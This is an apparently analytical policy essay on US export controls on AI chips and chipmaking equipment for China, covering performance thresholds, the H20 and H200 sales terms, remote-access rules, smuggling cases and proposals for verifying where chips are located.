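A working processor is of little use for AI without enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to HBM and to more of the tools for making it. In early 2026 Huawei was still drawing on its stockpile of HBM from South Korean suppliers, and the controls meant it could not easily replace what it used.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the only Chinese company with a well-documented route to making HBM in meaningful quantities. When Khan and colleagues were writing, it was a small producer of ordinary DRAM. American Affairs forecasts that CXMT will make mostly older generations, HBM2 and HBM2E, and a little of the newer HBM3. CXMT planned to start production at an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai by late 2026 and to raise about $4.2 billion on the stock market, partly for advanced memory.

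HBM is hard to make for much the same reason as a 7 nm chip. Losses build up at each step, and one bad memory chip can ruin the whole stack. American Affairs warns that forecasters often confuse three quantities: how much suitable DRAM a company can make, how many stacks it can assemble, and how many finished stacks pass a customer's tests. Only stacks that pass those tests add to the supply of AI chips.

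The controls have also created customers for Chinese toolmakers. CXMT lost access to American tools in January 2025, and American Affairs describes the company as a key place for Chinese suppliers to test and improve their machines. The HBM control could still serve its immediate purpose, which was to limit the number of AI chips that China could finish, because a memory shortage could hold back production while Chinese toolmakers were learning.

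### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

American Affairs argues that export controls sped up China's progress in making its own tools, and that the strategy of controlling chokepoints has "failed". Before October 2022, Chinese fabs preferred better foreign tools and were reluctant to risk production on local ones. After the controls took that choice away, the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and NAURA replaced American suppliers at SMIC, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC, and gained experience sooner than they otherwise would have. YMTC, which lost American tools in 2022, reportedly plans to equip its third fab entirely with Chinese ones. The essay predicts that by 2028 every new fab in China will be able to get half its tools from Chinese companies, which it says nobody would have thought possible in 2022.

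Some of CSET's figures support the view that export controls sped up China's toolmaking. China's share of the market for tools that polish wafers flat rose from 1.5 per cent in 2022 to almost 11 per cent in 2023, just after the October 2022 controls. Piotech gained nearly all its share of the market for chemical vapour deposition tools in 2023 and 2024. CSET now says that the controls "have accelerated China's push" to make its own equipment. The timing suggests a link, but Chinese fabs were also expanding quickly in those years, and the government was subsidising both fabs and toolmakers.

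Allen's reply is that China had chosen self-sufficiency long before. A government roadmap from 2015 set these targets:

- by 2020, Chinese suppliers provide half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nm chips;
- by 2025, they provide 30 per cent of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm chips, and China makes its own immersion machines;
- by 2030, China makes its own EUV machines.

The state also funded Chinese toolmakers early. AMEC received an investment from the state chip fund in 2015, and NAURA got $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Allen adds that China came to dominate solar cells, and the equipment for making them, without American export controls to provoke it. China can therefore build an industry without that pressure, but its chipmakers might have adopted local tools more slowly if they could still buy the best foreign ones.

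Allen's figures on research spending are more direct evidence. Spending at the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, and its growth rate fell somewhat after 2021. If the October 2022 rule had caused a boom, one would expect growth to have sped up. But the data leave out SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, where much of the new effort may have gone. Allen also suggests that Chinese fabs' stockpiling of foreign tools may have temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones.

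Both sides agree that the controls made the Chinese government and Chinese companies more determined to replace foreign tools. Allen doubts that this determination led to faster progress, because the same controls deprived Chinese toolmakers of American parts and expertise.

The effect of the controls on Chinese toolmakers probably differs by type of tool. In etching, deposition and polishing, Chinese companies already had usable products and mainly lacked customers, so the controls very likely helped them. In lithography, they had no product good enough to sell, and there is little sign that the controls have sped up their progress. China missed its 2025 target for immersion machines, although it had set that target before any of the new controls. Memory makers have also found it easier than processor makers to switch to Chinese tools.

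So far, the controls have hurt China's AI chipmaking more than they have helped it. SMIC would almost certainly make more and better chips with EUV machines than it does with quadruple patterning. McGuire (2025) told Congress that the tool controls, despite their gaps, had slowed China's advanced chipmaking. This balance could change if the customers and experience Chinese companies gain under the controls eventually help them solve lithography too.

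American Affairs argues that Washington can now hold back Chinese toolmakers only by relaxing the controls, so that foreign competitors can win back their customers. It may be too late for that, because in late 2025 Chinese officials reportedly began telling chipmakers unofficially that at least half of the tools in new fabs should be Chinese, with more leeway for advanced fabs. Officials would have little reason to drop this quota just because American companies could sell freely again. Allen and CNAS both think no change in American policy would persuade China to give up its goal of self-sufficiency. Lifting the controls would therefore win back only part of the market for American toolmakers, while immediately giving China's advanced fabs access to better machines.

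## Where to draw the line on chip sales to China

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on calculation speed and one on the speed of its connections to other chips. Customers would hardly notice the difference between a chip just above a limit and one just below it, but only the chip below could go to China without a licence, so designers had good reason to aim just under a limit.

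Nvidia twice slowed a chip's connections so that it could sell the chip to China. The A800 was an A100 with connections slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 was a version of the H100 with connections slowed from 900 to 400. Neither chip lost any speed in AI calculations. The H800 could do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 15,832. That is more than three times the limit of 4,800, but the chip was still legal because of its slower connections.

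Slow connections between chips mainly hinder training, and engineers can partly compensate with software that sends less data across them. CSET quotes the US government's judgement that the altered chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Chinese companies could buy these chips for about a year. Allen and Goldston (2025) report in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s.

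### The October 2023 thresholds

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the limit on connection speed and judged chips by two other measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

TPP is almost the same as the 2022 score. Most AI chips can work with numbers of several bit lengths, so the exporter calculates TPP for each length and uses the highest result. The area includes all the processing silicon made with the raised transistors typical of 16 nm and below, but excludes memory stacks.

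BIS added a limit on performance density to stop Chinese buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. CSET explains that simply lowering the performance limit would also have restricted gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips. Density separates new chips from old ones because a better design on a newer node does more calculations in the same area. Exporters also have to add up the performance of the chips on a circuit board, so a designer cannot avoid the rule by splitting one processor into several on the same board.

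The table shows how the rule treated data-centre chips bound for China.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 25 days' notice to BIS, which can object |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 25 days' notice to BIS, which can object |
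| Anything lower | | None |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres need only the notice, and only if their TPP is 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming chip, is in this group.

The A800 was on the wrong side of the new line. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was on the right side.

| | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | 624 | 296 |
| TPP | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 |
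| Area | 826 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91 |
| Requirement | Licence | None |

The H20's TPP is only 1.3 per cent below 2,400, the point at which a chip of its density would have needed notice. Nvidia reached that figure by disabling most of the H100's computing power. That reduced the density as well as the TPP, because disabled silicon still counts towards a chip's area.

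The rule also did not restrict older chips. The Titan V that a Chinese military academy had ordered still needed no licence under the chip thresholds. Nvidia did not sell it for data centres, and with a density of about 2.2 it would have fallen outside even the data-centre limits.

BIS had closed one gap but opened another by no longer limiting connection speed, which let Nvidia give the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes a second. Nvidia also gave the H20 faster memory, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second against the H100's 3,350. The H20 was much worse than the H100 at training models, but it was well suited to running finished ones, whose speed depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory. After BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Chinese companies could still get it by buying H20s.

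CSET noted in its guide to the 2023 rule that the Biden administration expected to update the thresholds every year. Regular updates limit how long any one design can be sold, but Chinese buyers can stock up before each update, as Chinese fabs did with lithography machines.

### The Diffusion Rule and the H20

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before leaving office, extending the chip controls to most of the world. The rule put countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies faced few restrictions, most other countries had quotas, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed under a presumption of denial. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models. It changed little for China itself, though the quotas were partly meant to stop Chinese companies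 from getting chips through third countries.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and told BIS staff not to enforce it. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with the many countries in the second group.

By then the new administration had stopped sales of the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence, as would any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed. The 2023 rule had left out both features. But the restriction lasted only about three months. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration then assured Nvidia it could resume shipments. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales to China.

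### The terms for the H200

President Trump went much further after meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the two discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced generation at the time. On 8 December, according to JD Supra, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 and AMD the MI325X, for 25 per cent of the proceeds.

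The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20. It calculates as fast as the H800, which BIS banned in 2023, and has faster connections and memory.

BIS set out the terms in January 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The chips must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. An exporter also has to show that:

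- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use foundry capacity needed for American customers;
- the product's total processing performance shipped to China will be no more than half of what the exporter has shipped to American users since launch;
- no military or weapons-related buyer will own the chips or use them remotely;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and secure the site, and has named any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran;
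- cloud companies and their customers will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment in the United States.

TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the testing requirement brings them through the United States on their way to China. The government can then charge a 25 per cent import tariff, which avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the tariff covers chips within the same performance thresholds.

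These terms largely solve the problem of chips designed to fit a threshold. A company cannot create a product for China alone, because the rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States and caps sales to China at half of American sales. This time BIS seems to have set the limit to fit existing chips, since AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the 21,000 limit. The rule also counts memory speed, which the 2023 thresholds ignored.

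The January rule is closer to the old American policy of keeping China a generation or two behind than to Jake Sullivan's 2022 aim of keeping as large a lead as possible. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's press release that controls should change as technology does, and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". But the rule doesn't raise its limits automatically, so each further loosening needs a new decision.

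Some of the conditions are hard to check. Testing a sample can confirm what a chip does, but not who will use it. The clause on model weights, read literally, would stop a Chinese cloud company or its customers from publishing a model trained on H200s for anyone to download, which is how many Chinese developers release their models. To enforce the clause, BIS would have to find out which chips a developer had used. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, which would leave them less time to check.

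### Beijing's limits on buying

The United States approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government then kept most of the chips out. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that very few of the chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

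The first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that they were supposed to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have enough power to run them.

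By November, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended on 25 October, because that many chips would cost $12 billion even at $20,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales to China, or the estimate is too high.

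Beijing's policy lets China use American chips to fill gaps without giving Nvidia enough of the market to threaten Huawei. Chinese AI companies lose out, because they wanted more chips than their government would let in.

### The halt in November 2026

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, had resigned five days earlier over extramarital affairs, including one with a Chinese businesswoman whom some suspect of spying. The day before Kress spoke, the government had issued new licence requirements for advanced chips sent to five other countries. Nvidia also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls.

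Huang returned to China on 23 November, but politicians in both countries were moving away from the deal. *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, reports that the state newspaper *Global Times* warned readers not to see the reinstatement as a sign of looser controls. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration once the Democrats took control of Congress in January.

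At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opposed sales as strongly as the Democrats did. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," he said (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put profit ahead of national security. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

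### The argument for selling

Huang argues that a ban would give Huawei a protected market. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) describes him as arguing that licensed sales would preserve American influence. In an April 2026 podcast quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), he said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

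The argument depends partly on software. AI engineers write much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that code to Huawei's chips takes time and money. As long as Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, they have less reason to switch, and Huawei has fewer customers to help it find and fix faults in its own platform.

Sales also pay for research. Varas and Varadarajan put American chip companies' research spending at 17 to 20 per cent of revenue. At that rate, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in Chinese sales would support between $400 million and $480 million of research.

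Khan made a similar case in 2021 for continued sales to Chinese civilian buyers. But Khan's plan first put strict controls on chipmaking tools, so that China would depend on imported chips regardless of what its government wanted. By 2026 China had stockpiled foreign tools and was making 7 nm chips. Its dependence on imports then rested much more on the choices of Chinese buyers, and Beijing was overruling their choices.

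Khan also wanted to use China's dependence as leverage over who got the chips and what they did with them. The H200 terms include vetting, but the US government mainly asked for money in return. If it comes to rely on its 25 per cent share of the sales, it may be slower to stop them.

The argument about research money is much weaker than it was in 2021. Chipmakers had nobody to replace their Chinese customers then, but they had other buyers during the 2026 shortage. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that when uncertainty over the rules delayed H200 sales in March, Nvidia moved factory capacity to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered. If Nvidia can sell everything it makes, losing China costs it little research money. That could change once supply catches up with demand.

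### The argument for denial

CNAS argues that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American companies and their allies. Five American technology companies planned to spend almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure, but could not buy all the chips they wanted. TSMC's chief executive said in late 2025 that demand for its advanced production was about three times what it could supply. New fabs take two to four years to build, and high-bandwidth memory requires three to four times as many wafers as the same amount of ordinary memory.

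Although the H200 is an older chip, it needs many of the same scarce inputs as newer ones, including advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. CNAS therefore doubts that any exporter could honestly certify that its sales to China do not reduce American supply. But each H200 exported probably reduces that supply by less than one chip, because the H200 uses an older process than the newer Vera Rubin, which is made on TSMC's 3 nm process, where the shortage is worst. CNAS also says that packaging had become less of a constraint.

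The chips in Hong Kong complicate both sides' arguments. If Reuters' figure is right, 600,000 H200s there were neither tying Chinese companies to American technology nor easing the American shortage.

Another reason to deny sales is that computing power is useful for almost anything, and CSET had found that the Chinese military gets both chips and AI models from civilian companies. CNAS adds that even an honest civilian buyer can help the military indirectly. If Alibaba fills its data centres with H200s, it needs fewer Chinese chips, which leaves more of them for the military.

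CSET's later work therefore supports denial more than Khan's did, but with reservations. Its 2023 guide predicted that the thresholds would force Chinese companies to rely on stockpiles and weaker chips, but would also put more pressure on them to find Chinese suppliers. It called the effect on China's military modernisation "an open question".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to stop sales of both powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. His position is more consistent than banning chips while Chinese fabs can still buy tools, the approach Flynn warned against in 2020. Amodei and Huang both have a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and needs scarce chips, while Nvidia wants as many customers as possible.

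CNAS answers the argument about dependence by noting that Beijing is spending billions on its own chips anyway, and that hardware alone does not tie customers to a supplier for long. But the dispute depends more on what limits Huawei's output. In 2026 Huawei had plenty of customers but was short of working processors and high-bandwidth memory. Under those conditions, H200s sold to Chinese companies replace few Huawei chips and mostly add to China's total computing power. A ban gives Huawei little extra business in the short run, because it could not make many more chips to sell.

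The balance would shift if Chinese factories produced more AI chips than the country's most eager buyers wanted. Nvidia's chips would then compete with Huawei's for the same orders, and selling them could slow Huawei down, as Khan had intended. But by then Beijing would have even less reason to let Nvidia's chips in.

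## Smuggling and remote access to controlled chips

A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced AI chip could still rent one in a foreign data centre, which was usually legal, or buy a smuggled one.

In January 2021, CSET's Khan called cloud computing a "backdoor" to controlled chips and wanted cloud companies to vet their large customers. In Khan's example, a Chinese organisation uses a US shell company and proxy servers to rent computing power anonymously from American firms. In practice, Chinese AI developers could rent openly from data centres in South-East Asia because no export rule prohibited it.

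### Why renting was not an export

Someone who rents a chip sends it data and gets results back, but the chip stays where it is. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power this way was not subject to export controls, and confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS took the same view of software on American servers, as long as foreign users could run it but not download it.

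That approach makes sense if the danger is that a buyer will copy a chip or put it in a weapon, because a renter can do neither. But an AI developer mainly needs the calculations, and can train a model on rented chips and then download it.

In November 2023 BIS closed a related gap by requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips were going somewhere else. A Chinese company could no longer freely buy Nvidia's best chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could still rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

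The first attempts to regulate the renting of controlled chips failed. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training powerful AI models. The proposal was close to Khan's idea, but the Biden administration left office without finalising the rule. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS clear authority over remote access, but the Senate did not pass it in that Congress.

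In October 2024, BIS also began a scheme that let data centre operators get chips faster if they passed a "thorough" review, which might include details of their customers, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The host country's government had to give assurances too. But an operator that wanted Chinese customers could stay out of the scheme, because exports of the chips to most countries did not yet need a licence.

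The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have removed that option by requiring licences worldwide. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, and the promised replacement took 18 months. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

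Abandoning the rule also left companies unsure whether the 2023 restriction on Chinese-owned firms abroad still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) points out that the guidance did not require legitimate data centres to stop using chips they already had.

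### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule controls chips according to how the data centre will use them and does not redefine renting as an export.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another embargoed country. In export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something will happen, so a seller cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions. The rule also covers chips already abroad, so a data centre's owner or operator needs a licence if the centre later starts providing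 that much computing power to such companies. BIS reviews applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H200 chips

The threshold is low for a leading AI company. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the threshold. A data centre just under the threshold could still train such a model, but would take almost three times as long.

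The rule adds up computing across "linked data centers" that share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing one customer's work among several connected sites. A customer might instead rent smaller amounts of computing from unrelated companies. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it could work for running finished models.

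The table compares the position just before the rule with the position after it. It assumes the chips are advanced enough to need a licence for China.

| Transaction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company buys chips for its own data centre in Malaysia | Licence | Licence |
| A Malaysian company buys chips to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese firms | No licence in practice | Licence |
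| A Malaysian company buys chips for Malaysian customers | No licence in practice | Licence |
| An American company buys chips for its data centre in Malaysia | No licence in practice | No licence, but the seller must report the sale |
| The same American company rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese firms | No licence in practice | Licence |

Under a separate part of the rule, shown in the third row, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, although they too can rent chips to customers the controls are meant to exclude. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, and BIS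 threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

Data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that do not may "face future export restrictions". BIS is probably threatening their future supply because it can do little about chips that a foreign company already owns. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable".

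The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. But much of the hardware that runs a recommender system can also train a language model, so officials would need to know what the customer was using it for.

Khan's example seems to fall largely outside the rule. Chips in a data centre in the United States have not left the country, so a Chinese shell company that rents them from an American provider would not trigger an export control. Khan also advised working with the countries that provide the computing, but the United States acted alone, and governments in South-East Asia now have to decide how far to cooperate. Malaysia said on 12 November that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of powerful chips. 박 (2026),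 in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, a Korean news report, quotes Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, who expected the American measures to reduce demand for AI computing across the region, especially in Malaysia.

Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write the rule it has to enforce. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had never seen that happen before. If Commerce officials are less committed to the rule than the people who wrote it, they have plenty of room to weaken it when they review applications.

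### How many chips are smuggled?

CSET's early reports gave much less attention to people reselling finished chips on a large scale. Khan's plan allowed sales to Chinese civilian buyers, so most companies would have had no reason to turn to smugglers. The main risk was that a civilian buyer in China would pass chips to the military, a problem CSET later documented in *Silicon Twist*. The October 2022 ban created a much larger group of customers for smuggled chips, including some of the world's richest internet companies.

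The sales reports that Khan proposed for countries of concern would not have included a chip that an honest seller shipped to Singapore and a dishonest buyer then sent on to China. Chips are also far easier to move than the chipmaking machines CSET concentrated on, because ordinary freight companies can carry a server full of them.

In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to work from the deals that journalists and investigators discover and guess how many others went undetected. The estimate is good evidence that smuggling was substantial, but it is too uncertain to show whether enforcement is improving from one year to the next.

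Smugglers usually work through a company in a country that can legally receive the chips. The company buys them, claims to be the final user or names a false one, and sends them on, often through further intermediaries.

American prosecutors have documented some of these deals. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s, some of them bound for China. President Trump said the same day that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. At $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, a small part of CNAS's median estimate.

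### The TSMC chips that reached Huawei

The most serious known failure of the controls may be one that did not require smuggling chips out of the United States. In October 2024 the Canadian research company TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips and found a processor made by TSMC, which American rules had barred from making chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching design. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

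Allen wrote in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million of these processors and Huawei had all of them. Huawei's newer Ascend 910C uses two of them, so 2 million would be enough for about a million chips, before packaging losses. If the officials were right, this failure gave Huawei more AI processors than the upper end of CNAS's estimate of the number smuggled in 2024, though each was much less powerful than the best Nvidia chips.

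Khan had expected the foreign direct product rule to stop Chinese companies from having TSMC make AI chips of their own design. The rule did apply here, but for it to work, TSMC would have had to know who the real customer was. A foundry can see a chip's design in detail, so it can more easily notice than most sellers that an order looks like a restricted AI processor.

BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025 and changed what foundries had to assume. If a designer is not on an approved list, the foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless there is specific evidence against it, such as confirmation from an approved packaging company that the chip has too few transistors. This makes it much harder for a foundry to rely on a customer's word. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer or its ultimate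 parent is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to distinguish legal renting from smuggling. It bought Nvidia chips for its data centres and rented out the computing power. Before November 2026, its Chinese customers could generally use the chips legally if they stayed in those data centres, but it was a crime for Megaspeed or an affiliate to send them to China without a licence.

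In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) relays reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nobody has established publicly how many of the chips left Megaspeed's data centres, so the $12 billion is not an estimate of smuggling. The Justice Department is investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls.

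NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang learned of an American investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list in June 2025. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that four government agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge of the decision, had not. Trump described the dispute as between officials who wanted to be friendly with China and others who wanted "a blowup".

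At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang publicly acknowledged for the first time that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he and Nvidia had long denied. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Huang blamed a complicated supply chain, in which the chips came "from our customers' customers' customer". He told the senators that Nvidia had complied with export law and had never knowingly diverted its technology.

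Huang also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips but was still investigating. Nvidia had tried to check the chips it sold to Megaspeed, many of which sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them. According to The Korea Times, Huang said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed was keeping it away from some of the boxes, and Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on the list. The general counsel had testified the day before, and the Associated Press described the two accounts as contradictory.

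Huang's testimony establishes that smuggling happens, but not how much or who is responsible. It also weakens the argument that sellers can police their own customers. Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world and Megaspeed was a multibillion-dollar customer, yet Nvidia could not get a full count of the chips. A small reseller has less money for inspections and less influence over its buyers.

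### Who can check?

BIS has few resources for this work. In December 2023 Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, complained that its budget was about $200 million, which she compared to the cost of a few fighter jets. In 2025 CNAS reported that BIS had only one export control officer for South-East Asia. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS must also check five countries' chip imports and the customer lists of foreign data centres, some of it within 90 days.

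The rule therefore relies heavily on chip exporters, foundries and data centres, which must check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership. These checks should catch an openly Chinese subsidiary, but are less likely to catch a shell company with a local owner and a convincing business plan, particularly if the seller is eager for the order. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, nevertheless expected the rule to affect China much more than adding one company to the Entity List would. That is plausible, because large data centres are hard to hide and their operators need a steady supply of new chips.

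CNAS recommends location verification, which would let officials or manufacturers check where a chip is without opening any boxes. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. The server then measures how long the reply took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds has come from no more than 1,000 kilometres away:

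10 milliseconds × 200 kilometres per millisecond ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review chip sales to China. Both bills have bipartisan support, but neither was law when Huang testified.

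Nvidia has argued that government-controlled backdoors or remote "kill switches" in chips would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. This objection is much stronger against a kill switch than against a location check, which need not give anyone control of the chip. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its responses. But Nvidia could lose sales if customers distrust even a harmless check. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American calls for tracking features.

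These checks also have practical limits. A chip cannot respond until it is installed, so a buyer could explain a missing response by saying that it had not installed the chip yet. Officials would have to set a deadline for the first check and follow up on chips that missed it. Smugglers might extract a chip's secret key and have another machine respond in its place, though doing this for thousands of chips would be much harder than forging a customs form. Chips already sold without a suitable feature might need new software, which a smuggler has no reason to install.

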